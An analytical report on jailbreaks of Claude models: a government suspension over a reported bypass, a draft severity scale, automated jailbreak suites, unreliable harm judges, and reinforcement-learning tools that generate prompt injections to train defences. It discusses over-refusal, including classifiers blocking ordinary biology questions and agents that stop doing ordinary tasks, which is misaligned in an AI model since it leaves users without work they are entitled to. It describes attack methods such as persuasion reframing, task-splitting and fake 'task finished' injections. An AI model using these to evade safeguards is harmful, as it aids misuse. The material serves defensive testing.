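At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing either model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

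In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company believed the order was based on one narrow bypass, which it had seen used to find a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It argued that recalling models over findings like this would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

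The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a fuller account of Amazon's report. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

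Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though that figure covers only the one known attack. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

### What "no universal jailbreak" leaves open

Throughout June, Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and nothing in Amazon's report contradicts that. The disagreement was about how much reassurance the claim should give. Compare two statements:

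There is one method that works on nearly every harmful task.

For nearly every harmful task, there is some method that works.

A universal jailbreak would work for every task an attacker might care about, but a safeguard without one could in principle still have a separate weakness for each task. The successes before launch are what one would expect in that case, though there are far too few of them to show it.

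The difference between universal and narrow jailbreaks still matters a great deal in practice. If an attacker needs 20 kinds of help and each jailbreak takes five days to develop, preparing a universal jailbreak takes five days, while preparing 20 narrow ones takes 100 and gives the company many more chances to notice. Anthropic relies on this delay. It began keeping customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days so it could investigate jailbreaks, and it accepted that some customers would dislike the change.

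But an attacker who needs only one kind of help spends five days whether the jailbreak is narrow or broad. Someone with a single valuable target may need only one working exploit, and Trajectory Labs got one for Firefox. A narrow jailbreak can also be a first step towards a broader one, as the UK institute's work showed.

Anthropic says it deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which get the model to answer requests inside the margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a particular dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. It classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor.

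For Amazon's technique, that judgement holds for finding the vulnerabilities but is more debatable for the exploit code. In a later post on its safeguards, Anthropic classed finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find as low-risk, but classed exploit development as high-risk work that Fable 5 should block. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* accordingly described the technique as a bypass of the built-in safeguards. Anthropic called it a borderline case, saying that it involved only routine defensive work of a kind the safeguards block out of caution. That is a reasonable argument about harm, but the classifier still let through a type of work it was meant to stop.

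The government had a reason to act before anyone had settled this. A model with Mythos 5's abilities was available to the public, and a credible tester had reported a way past the safeguards. Officials could not know from the report alone whether the same technique would also work for more dangerous tasks. Yet someone could have checked quickly whether other public models did the same things, and the order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was meant to help. On the published evidence, recalling both models was out of proportion to what Amazon found, though most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

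### A draft scale of severity

Anthropic argued that the episode had been harder to resolve because the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. In July it published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informative) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

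Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** on how many distinct targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill does it take to turn the known technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker get hold of the technique?

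If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the finding CJS-0. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise that level, for example if the jailbreak has exposed a critical vulnerability in widely used software or if no quick repair exists, but they may not lower it.

The table applies the draft to the reported cases. The levels are estimates from the published descriptions and not official ratings.

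| Case | Capability gain | Breadth | Likely level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pliny's screenshots | None, if the information was already public | Several topics, some outside cybersecurity | CJS-0 |
| Amazon's report | None, if other models can do the same | A number of vulnerabilities | CJS-0 |
| The public bounty's two jailbreaks | Little or none, since the tasks were simple | One task each | CJS-0 or 1 |
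| Trajectory Labs' Firefox exploit | Little on Opus 4.8, perhaps much more on Fable 5 | Narrow | CJS-1 or 2 |
| The UK institute's jailbreak | Unclear | Several kinds of question and some multi-step work | CJS-2 or higher if completed |

On this scale, the finding that led to Fable 5's withdrawal from the market was among the least serious. The finding that deserved the most attention was already in the system card on launch day. The institute's technique would score low on discoverability while it stayed confidential, but its breadth was growing.

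The draft does not specify which software flaws to use when comparing models, and the rating of Amazon's report depends on that choice. Anthropic compared models on the vulnerabilities that Amazon had found, and weaker models found them too. A better test would use the technique on software whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can find. If Fable 5 found those as well, the capability gain would be well above zero. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but all the comparisons it described used the examples in the report.

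Capability gain also depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it that month would have been serious, but today the same output would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. Scoring jailbreaks this way is sensible for deciding what to repair first, but it also means that a jailbreak can be rated less serious because a rival has released a capable model with weaker safeguards, even though attackers are now better off.

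A low discoverability score can also mislead because others may find the technique independently, as happened with fake chain-of-thought attacks. The draft gives a score of zero to a technique that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

The scale would probably still have helped in June, because officials and Anthropic could have argued about one question, whether the capability gain was zero, and run other models to find out. Anthropic has since opened a HackerOne programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks and promised to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It has also offered the government earlier access to the models and their safeguards.

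### The cost of false alarms

A classifier with a wide safety margin blocks a lot of legitimate work, mainly because legitimate requests are so much more common than malicious ones. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, a classifier that catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others will block 99 attacks and about 10,000 legitimate requests in every million.

The safeguards disrupted legitimate use most in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results, when the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In the company's tests, an August update cut the number of biology queries redirected to a weaker model by about 85%. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design were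 still redirected, so professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for much of their work.

The system card's over-refusal test showed little sign of this. Without Anthropic's standing instructions, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of sensitive but legitimate requests, compared with 0.35% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran the test with the classifiers and the switch to Opus active, and counted the requests that the model declined to engage with. If Opus 4.8 answered a biology question in Fable 5's place, the test probably did not count it as a refusal, even though the user did not get the model they had chosen. Developers who use fallbacks should count them separately from refusals.

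The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the false alarms were worth accepting because, without the safeguards, Anthropic would not have released the model to the public and users would have had Opus 4.8 all the time. By thezvi's estimate, the safeguards fired on about 5% of ordinary queries. The argument is persuasive for someone who writes or does mathematics, but less so for a biologist, for whom Fable 5 at launch was mostly Opus 4.8, or for a developer whose software stops when a request is blocked.

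The Decoder reported that users had already found the first release too restrictive, and that the new classifier, built to block Amazon's technique, flagged harmless requests more often during everyday coding and debugging. Anthropic had accepted more interruptions for a very large number of programmers to block a technique that it said gave attackers nothing new. It may have had little choice, since the controls were still in force when it built the classifier.

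### What changed with Fable 5.1

Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, is meant to block less than Fable 5 did. Anyone may now use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, but not to write exploits for them. Most of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June is therefore allowed in Fable 5.1.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the cyber safeguards in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, intervene about 60% less often per session. Part of that reduction comes from permitting vulnerability finding rather than from recognizing harmless requests more accurately. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the company kept a wide safety margin because the new model is better at hacking, and the safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Opus 5.

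The testing changed too. The new card has separate evaluations of what the safeguards cover, including vulnerability finding and secure and defensive coding, so legitimate security work is tested as well as attacks. To test robustness, Anthropic used its own adaptive test, commissioned two outside organisations and had Gray Swan run automated attacks on the safeguards. Gray Swan's bounties in June had largely excluded automated attacks.

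Anthropic also changed its main claim. In June it reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and in September that it had no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. The new claim depends on harm as well as breadth, so a narrow jailbreak with terrible consequences would now count. But critical is the top level of the draft scale, so the claim would still be true if testers had found a jailbreak one level below.

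## One automated jailbreak suite run on three Claude versions

In September 2026 Anthropic reran its automated hacking attacker on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found them about equally robust. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports a test of both models, and of the older Opus 4.8, at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) in Turin. The test used a much broader range of harmful requests and found Fable 5.1 about three times as easy to jailbreak as Fable 5. Anthropic had already released all three models, so these were not beta tests. But a developer could run the same suite on every build before release to see whether a new version is easier to jailbreak than the last.

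AI4I's *Jailbreaks and Frontier Models* (2026) dates the first report, on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, to 15 June, three days after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. A later revision added Fable 5.1 and stricter judging.

### The requests and the attacks

The suite has 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. They range from malware and child exploitation to insults, copyright infringement and financial advice. The attacker sees only the text that the target returns, as an outsider would. An open-weight model without safety training writes the attacks, since an ordinary model might refuse to. The laboratory's own free software, HackAgent, runs four families of attack:

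- **Fixed disguises:** the software encodes the request, splits it up or puts it in a stock frame such as a role-play. Each request gets six disguises, whatever the target replies.
- **Persuasion:** the attacker model rewrites the request once, for example as a hypothetical or an appeal to authority, without seeing a reply first.
- **Repeated rewriting:** the attacker model reads each refusal and revises the request, for up to 12 rounds in eight parallel conversations.
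- **Tree search:** this is TAP, the branching search that Google adapted to test Gemini, run here to a depth of three levels.

During an attack, a fast automated scorer rates each reply. These scores guide the search and stop it once an attack seems to have worked. A panel of other models then judges every apparent success. In the June report, two of three judges had to agree that a reply was harmful. The revision required four of five.

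The study counts a whole tree search as one attempt, so the success rate for tree search is a share of requests. It counts the fixed disguises as six attempts per request, which makes their success rate look lower by comparison.

### Results by family

Fixed disguises succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts. In June the panel confirmed 85 successes in 46,956 attempts against Opus 4.8. Even if every success involved a different request, the disguises worked for only about 1.1% of requests. This is good evidence that Anthropic's models now resist these well-known disguises, but a new one could still work.

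Tree search succeeded on 5.0% to 8.8% of requests, depending on the model. The successful attacks mostly changed the apparent purpose of a request without hiding its meaning, for instance by presenting it as security training, so a filter that looks for odd encodings would not catch them.

Most successes came in the first one or two rounds, and Franco concludes that more rounds help the attacker little. The study is weak evidence for that, because the tree search ended after three levels. A person who spends days adapting one method, as the testers at Trajectory Labs did before Fable 5's launch, might get much further.

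### Why the newer version did worse

Only the persuasion and tree search families ran on all 7,826 requests against every version, so they give the fairest comparison. The table shows their combined success rates.

| Judging rule | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three judges agree (June) | 7.59% | 3.32% | Not tested |
| Four of five judges agree (revision) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

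Each rate is based on 15,652 attempts, so chance alone cannot explain the rise from 2.72% to 8.19%. Most of the rise came from persuasion, which worked on 0.54% of requests against Fable 5 in June and at least 7.6% against Fable 5.1. That minimum follows from the other Fable 5.1 results, since the rates for persuasion and tree search average 8.19% and tree search reached 8.8% at most.

Anthropic got a similar result in its own tests, in which it sent both models harmful requests in seven languages, without standing instructions or the extra safeguards it uses in production. Fable 5.1 gave a harmful response to 5.33% of the requests and Fable 5 to 3.06%. Anthropic's reviewers also found that Fable 5.1 was somewhat more likely to accept a framing that made a harmful request look legitimate. For example, it was slightly more likely to speak as an extremist if the user called this an academic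 or historical exercise.

A newer version can be weaker because further training changes the whole model. Training that improves coding or helpfulness can also change how the model responds to a plausible excuse, and nobody will notice unless a test covers that behaviour. Chance may also contribute. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that even models with the same training have different weaknesses.

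Fable 5.1 became weaker in some areas but not others. Its resistance to hacking requests depends heavily on separate classifiers, which Anthropic can carry over from one version to the next, while its resistance to requests for insults or misinformation depends more on the model itself. This difference may explain why Anthropic's hacking test showed no loss of resistance while AI4I's broader suite showed a large one.

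Standing instructions also seem to make up for much of the loss. When Anthropic repeated its test with the instructions it uses in the Claude app, the two models gave harmless responses 99.53% and 99.54% of the time. That test used direct requests without a persuasive attacker, so the app's users may still be somewhat more exposed than before. Developers who connect to Fable 5.1 without such instructions have the most reason to worry.

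The weak points also differed between versions. Franco found Opus 4.8 most exposed on technical requests, Fable 5 on requests for information, and Fable 5.1 on requests where persuasion is effective. A company that chose a model by its overall rate could pick the one most exposed on the task it has in mind. Franco recommends a new assessment for every version and every category of harm, even after a minor upgrade.

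### Refusals and empty replies

Sometimes the target returned an empty reply, which the main results count as a failed attack. An empty reply can mean that a classifier blocked the request or that the connection failed. As with attacks that an agent never encounters, the success rate depends on whether testers count these attempts.

Leaving out the empty replies changes the tree-search results considerably. Franco writes that the gap between two of the versions then falls to exactly zero, but the table gives 9.74% and 12.07%, so the claim seems to be a mistake. Both figures are higher than any version's rate over all attempts, which never exceeded 8.8%. At least 27% of the attempts behind the 12.07% must therefore have produced an empty reply.

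If classifiers caused the empty replies, the lower rate is correct for the complete product, because the attacker got nothing. The higher rate better describes the model's own resistance, which matters when a company relaxes its classifiers, as Anthropic did for biology in August. If faulty connections caused the empty replies, the lower rate overstates the product's defences. A test suite should therefore record refusals, blocks and errors separately.

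Tests of knowledge have the same problem. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had higher raw scores than Fable 5 on older text-based tests, but that Fable 5 was more accurate than GPT-5 on the questions Fable 5 did not refuse.

### How much the judges matter

With the stricter panel, the measured success rates on the two matched families fell by 24% for Opus 4.8 and 18% for Fable 5, most likely because of the new judges and voting rule. But Opus 4.8 was still 2.1 times as easy to jailbreak as Fable 5, compared with 2.3 times under the old rule, so the comparison between the models is more reliable than either rate.

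AI4I used a panel because a single automated judge tends to reward a reply that opens with an offer to help, even if nothing harmful follows. False successes can be very common. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people read 6,642 replies that one automated judge had flagged as harmful and agreed that only 1,437 (22%) were. The researchers then tested four other judges on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing, which would be right half the time.

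False successes accumulate over many attempts, just as real ones do. A judge that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless replies would produce a false success in about 63% of searches that make 1,000 attempts. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a Best-of-N attack that made up to 10,000 attempts per request looked like the strongest attack on one model, but it was the weakest after the researchers corrected for false successes.

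A panel confirms fewer false successes than a single judge, but a strict voting rule can also miss more of the real ones. Suppose each judge is wrong about 20% of replies of either kind, and the judges err independently:

| Rule | Harmless replies wrongly confirmed | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 20% |
| Two of three | 10% | 10% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 26% |

The four-of-five rule suits researchers who want to be sure the jailbreaks they report are real. It is less suitable for a developer deciding whether a product is safe to release, because the developer would rather read some false alarms than miss a real weakness.

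Real judges don't err independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on a different task, recognising contradictions. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, and the researchers calculated that the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. With the same correlation, five judges would be equivalent to about two. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that judges could agree almost unanimously and still be wrong. AI4I's judges are newer and larger than the ones it tested and probably make fewer mistakes, but they could share blind spots too.

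The panel also cannot recover successes that the first scorer missed, because it reads only flagged replies. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) shows how large this kind of error can be. Eight models sorted the same 900 replies into refusals, evasions, harmful answers and gibberish. One judge found harmful answers in 1.0% of the replies and another in 24.8%.

On a second set of 900 replies, the small model Llama 3.1 8B identified none of the harmful answers. It still agreed with the study's reference judge on 78% of the replies, because most were obvious refusals. It mislabelled most of the harmful answers as evasions, which the instructions defined as replies that retreat into fiction, disclaimers or a general overview without harmful detail. Many attacks had produced harmful answers written in those styles. Persuasion and tree search rely on similar reframing, so a weak first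 scorer could miss many of their successes.

Stronger judges probably missed some harmful answers too. People who labelled a sample of the replies in Bin Safi's study found harmful answers in an estimated 27% and 28% of the two sets, while the reference judge found them in 17% and 15%. Those estimates come from fewer than 200 replies, and the people often disagreed with the reference judge about what counted as an evasion. Bin Safi recommends publishing how often each judge used each label, which takes little work and makes it easy to spot a judge that never finds a harmful answer.

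Judges can also err in the other direction. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* found in a human audit that its main judge, WildGuard, labeled many refusals as compliance but rarely labeled compliance as refusal. A developer therefore has to check its own judge against human labels before correcting a measured rate.

A false success can also make AI4I's suite miss a real one. When the fast scorer wrongly marks an attack as successful, the search stops. The panel later rejects the reply, and the study records a failure even though another round might have succeeded. A suite with enough money could have the panel check each apparent success immediately and resume the search if the panel rejects it.

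### A different attacker and a partial campaign

The second round used a different attacker model, so the comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 doesn't isolate the change in the target. A more persuasive attacker could have produced part of the threefold rise. Anthropic's tests make it likely that Fable 5.1 is weaker without standing instructions, but they show a smaller rise of about three-quarters.

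AI4I could settle much of this with little extra testing. The persuasion attacks do not depend on the target's replies, so it could send all of June's messages to Fable 5.1 unchanged. It could also run the new attacker on Fable 5. Developers who plan to compare versions should save every attack, including those that failed, and keep the old attacker available.

A software fault stopped the repeated-rewriting campaign against Fable 5 after 27 of the 55 subcategories, and the June campaign against Opus 4.8 covered only 38. Franco calls the 4.30% success rate against Fable 5 a lower bound. The number of successes is a lower bound, since more attacks could only have added to it, but testing the remaining subcategories could have raised or lowered the rate.

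### Whether the harms were serious

A single success rate counts an insult the same as working ransomware. In June the panel confirmed 477 tree-search successes against Fable 5. Of these, 105 concerned advice and decisions (such as medical or financial ones), 102 concerned child safety, and 101 concerned social harms (such as insults and discrimination). Only three concerned cybersecurity, compared with 83 for Opus 4.8. This suggests that Fable 5's classifiers worked well in the area they were built for. They were not designed to stop everything in the suite. For example, Anthropic excludes fraud and scams that involve no malware from the scope of its cyber classifiers.

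The panel decided whether a reply was harmful, not whether it gave anyone an ability they lacked. Anthropic's draft severity scale uses the second standard, and by that standard many of the successful attacks may be minor. Anthropic's reviewers found that the newest model sometimes described grooming tactics in detail when a user claimed a protective purpose. They judged that this would not help an abuser much, because the same detail appears in literature on protecting children. That argument is reasonable for information, but other replies, such as a convincing suicide note or a stream of personalised abuse, can hurt someone even though any competent writer could have produced them.

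Nobody ran the code in the cybersecurity replies during judging, so some of it may not work. Anthropic's hacking test is stricter because a program checks whether the attack achieved its goal. Judging each reply separately can also miss serious misuse. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and never got a working exploit from that model alone. In four sessions, though, the testers got a working exploit by splitting the task into harmless-looking requests and using a weaker model to help. A panel reading those replies one at a time would probably have judged most of them harmless.

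## Two attack tools compared: more successes, weaker training

Franco counted successful attacks to compare three versions of Claude. Developers also train their models on successful attacks. In November 2026, He, Wang and colleagues compared two published attack tools in *PIPETTE* and found that the one with more successes usually supplied worse training material.

### The experiment

Both tools use reinforcement learning to train an attacker model that writes indirect prompt injections. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) and *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), which introduced RL-Hammer, test how well existing defences hold up. The experiment judges both tools as sources of training data, which neither team mainly designed its tool to be.

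He and colleagues ran each tool for 250 rounds against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 560 practice tasks, and kept every attack that worked. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The totals understate PISmith's lead, because at default settings PISmith made about 16,000 attempts and RL-Hammer about 32,000. About 45% of PISmith's attempts succeeded, compared with 13% of RL-Hammer's.

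The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection and tested both copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, the framework CAISI used, with three attacks that were not used to train either copy. ChatInject is a static attack that imitates the markers separating speakers in a chat. TAP and a genetic search, which keeps promising attacks and mutates them, are adaptive and get about 250 attempts per task. Each copy's score is the success rate of whichever attack worked best against it, which was 19 of the 40 tasks (47.5%) for the copy trained on PISmith's attacks and 11 (27.5%) for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

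He and colleagues repeated the comparison with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and with a second training method. The first method, reinforcement learning, rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. The second, imitation, trains it to copy what the original model did when there was no attack. The table also shows how many of 97 tasks each trained model completed with no attack present. Before training, Qwen3-4B completed 60 and Llama completed 39.

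| Model and training method | Hijacked tasks of 40, RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked tasks of 40, PISmith's attacks | Ordinary tasks of 97, RL-Hammer's attacks | Ordinary tasks of 97, PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 53 | 59 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 48 | 52 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 29 | 25 |
| Llama, imitation | 6 | 8 | 15 | 16 |

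PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups. In the fourth, Qwen3-4B trained by imitation, it did better by one task.

### What 40 hard tasks can establish

The result depends heavily on the first row, since the other gaps are only one or two tasks. Four coin tosses give at least three heads almost a third of the time, so "three out of four" adds little evidence by itself. If the two copies had been tested on separate random samples of 40 tasks, chance would produce a gap of eight or more about one time in ten. Both copies faced the same 40 tasks, which could make the evidence considerably stronger, depending on how much their failures overlap.

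Over-refusal may also explain part of the gap, since in the first row the copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks completed six fewer ordinary tasks than the other copy.

The 40 tasks were deliberately chosen to be hard to defend. Making 250 attempts at every task would have cost too much, so He et al. selected from those where simple static attacks had already broken an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The 47.5% therefore comes from a stress test of known weak spots and is a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed across all tasks, let alone in a real product.

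The experiment is good evidence that a larger collection of successful attacks does not guarantee a better defence, but it is too small to show that more successes generally make training worse.

### One technique in a thousand wordings

He and colleagues' explanation is that an attacker rewarded for success repeats whatever works, as the attacker Perez and colleagues trained in 2022 did. Once the attacker finds that it can, for example, convince the agent that the user's task is already finished, it gets the most reward by using that trick on every task.

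Suppose a tool collects 1,000 working attacks. In 940 of them the text pretends that the user's task is finished, in 50 it presents the attacker's goal as an item on the agent's to-do list, and in ten it claims to come from an administrator. All 1,000 texts differ, because they contain different names, account numbers and phrasing. But if you pick two at random, the chance that they use the same technique is

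0.94² + 0.05² + 0.01² ≈ 0.89

The inverse of this number gives the effective number of techniques, about 1.13, so the collection is barely more varied than one with a single technique.

If a developer trains on a random 100 of these attacks, there is about a 35% chance that none of them uses the administrator claim. If the model learns to resist only the first technique, the attack success rate when the whole collection is replayed would fall from 100% to 6%, although two of the three techniques still work and the training included no fourth. A tool that found only 300 attacks, 50 for each of six techniques, would look less impressive, but its attacks would probably train the model better.

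The example also suggests how a larger collection could even do worse than a smaller one. If the amount of training is fixed, every extra copy of the common technique takes the place of an example of a rarer technique.

Both tools have features meant to keep attacks varied, but these features target the wording. PISmith rewards the attacker for choosing each token less predictably, and largely withdraws that reward once enough attacks succeed. RL-Hammer can reward attacks that share few words with each other or whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) are far apart. Its developers found that the attacker got these rewards by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, says the likely outcome is more copies of the same attacks without wider coverage.

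An earlier study by the same team is consistent with this. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) added RL-Hammer's attacks, which clustered on two templates, to a model's training. The average success rate of unfamiliar static attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

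### OpenAI's earlier attempt

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to ease the trade-off between success and variety that Perez and colleagues ran into. Their paper, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, measured the trade-off on jailbreaks of GPT-4 Turbo. An attacker trained only to succeed did so 96% of the time but scored 0.05 for variety of style. An attacker without that training succeeded 1% of the time but scored 0.67 for variety.

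When given only varied goals, OpenAI's attacker often changed the goal but kept the same approach, such as asking for a satirical article. So when the researchers rewarded it for differing from its earlier attempts, they removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal and compared only the rest, which they took to be the style. The resulting attacker succeeded 79% of the time and scored 0.48 for style.

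This still measures differences between texts. Beutel and colleagues found that an attacker could raise its score by adding arbitrary text, so they penalised long attacks. A rival method scored fairly well for variety even though its attacks looked much alike to a person. They concluded that the field had no agreed measure of diversity. The rival method's success rate averaged 69%, give or take 42 points, over three training runs. That spread is a good reason to want several runs of the PISmith and RL-Hammer comparison too. OpenAI later used several targets at once to keep GPT-Red's attacks varied.

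### Rewarding new techniques

PIPETTE, the system He and colleagues built in response, compares attacks by how they redirect the agent. A small language model reads each successful attack and describes its method, leaving out task details such as names and account numbers. A program then looks for 32 recurring components in these descriptions and represents each attack as a mixture of a few of them, because one injection often combines several techniques.

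When the attacker writes a new injection, another model judges how fully the known components explain it, which gives a score E from 0 to 1. The attacker earns a bonus of

s × (1 − E)

where s is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed. A working attack that relies on a familiar trick might have E = 0.9 and earn 0.1, while a working attack of a new kind might earn 0.9. A failed attack earns no bonus however original it is, so the attacker gains nothing by writing nonsense.

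PIPETTE rebuilds its list of components every 25 rounds, so a new technique soon stops earning the bonus. It also keeps the old entries, so the attacker cannot earn the bonus again by returning to an earlier technique.

PIPETTE's attacker succeeded on 70.54% of the practice tasks on Qwen3-4B and produced 8,299 working attacks, more than either rival. Training on its collection gave the best defence in all four setups. On Qwen3-4B, the strongest attack succeeded in eight of the 40 tasks after reinforcement learning and one after imitation. On Llama, it succeeded in four and two, respectively. A large collection therefore doesn't weaken training if the attacks are varied enough.

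The technique bonus may not fully explain PIPETTE's results. PIPETTE's attacker practised on 12 tasks per round, with six attacks on each, while the other tools practised on four tasks with 16 or 32 attacks each. Over 250 rounds it practised on three times as many tasks, which alone could have made its attacks more varied. In an earlier study, the team tested a similar bonus more directly by running RL-Hammer with and without it, then training a fresh model on the attacks from each block of 50 rounds. ChatInject's success rate against these models rose from 20% to 25% over the run without the bonus and fell from 50% to 20% over the run with it. These trends suggest that the bonus helped, but the final success rates differed by only five percentage points.

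### Keeping the agent useful

Training on better attacks did not prevent over-refusal. After imitation training on PIPETTE's collection, Llama completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, down from 39. Reinforcement learning did less damage. But it gives the agent no reward either for obeying the attacker or for resisting and then stopping before the user's task is finished, so the reward doesn't distinguish between the two mistakes.

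PIPETTE's own training method addresses this in two ways. The agent learns to check, before each action, whether the text it has just read is meant to redirect it and whether the action serves the user's request. The method also grades the agent's output token by token. It calculates how likely the agent would have been to write each token if told to ignore the injection, and how likely if told to obey it. Tokens that are more likely under the first instruction earn a higher reward.

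With this training, Qwen3-4B completed 63 of the 97 ordinary tasks (64.95%), up from 60 (61.86%), and Llama completed 40, up from 39. These results are good evidence that the training did not make the agents too cautious to do ordinary tasks, but the gains are too small to show that it made them more capable. Static attacks from AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against both models.

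The adaptive searches did better. On the three models that He and colleagues tested this way, the searches succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks after training, compared with up to 92.5% before. The attacker was a small model with no specific information about PIPETTE's defence, so a stronger one would probably find more. PIPETTE also attacks only the original model, so it does not check whether training creates new weaknesses.

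### Working through a list

PIPETTE learns its techniques from attacks that have already worked, so it can't list one that its attacker never finds. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) instead start from a list that people wrote in advance. The list comes from PIAtlas, their own classification of prompt injections, which *SoK* (2026) describes. PIAtlas has six classes, 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques, and AutoPI's version adds one sub-technique.

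For each scenario, AutoPI first tries a standard attack, then has a language model write one injection for every sub-technique on the list. If an injection fails, a judge diagnoses the failure and the attacker model writes up to three variants. AutoPI has no training phase and does not reward novelty. Coverage is the share of techniques that produced at least one success.

Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with three other adaptive attackers on AgentDojo, using the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. AutoPI succeeded with 31 of the 34 techniques, and the best of the other attackers with 22. But AutoPI broke only 42.9% of the scenarios, while an attacker trained by reinforcement learning broke 84.1% with the same amount of compute. Over 99% of that attacker's successes included some claim of authority. When AutoPI skipped the list of techniques and only reworked the standard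 attack repeatedly, it broke 68.2% of the scenarios but succeeded with only 20 techniques.

The rival is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants to know how often an attacker gets through, and the list is better for finding out which kinds of weakness remain. A general search can miss a lot. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique.

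AutoPI's lead in coverage partly reflects the choice of measure, because the same list of techniques guides its attacks and scores them. To check for this, Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label every attacker's successes in three separate runs, without showing it which tool wrote them, and counted a technique if two of the three runs found it. They also compared equal numbers of successes, which cut AutoPI's lead to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. On a measure of variety that doesn't use the list, AutoPI came out slightly ahead or behind depending on the embedding model. AutoPI probably finds more varied attacks, but by a smaller margin than the counts of 31 and 22 techniques suggest.

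Damianakis and Psounis did not train a model on AutoPI's attacks. They expect wide coverage to produce better training data, and PIPETTE's results make that plausible, but nobody has shown it for AutoPI.

### Who decides what counts as a different technique

PIPETTE uses one language model to describe the attacks and another to judge how new they are. He and colleagues have not compared the judge's assessments with people's. An attacker could add something unfamiliar to an old trick so that the description sounds new, even though the attack still works because of the old trick. The judge has instructions to give more weight to the critical parts of an attack, which should help if it can identify them.

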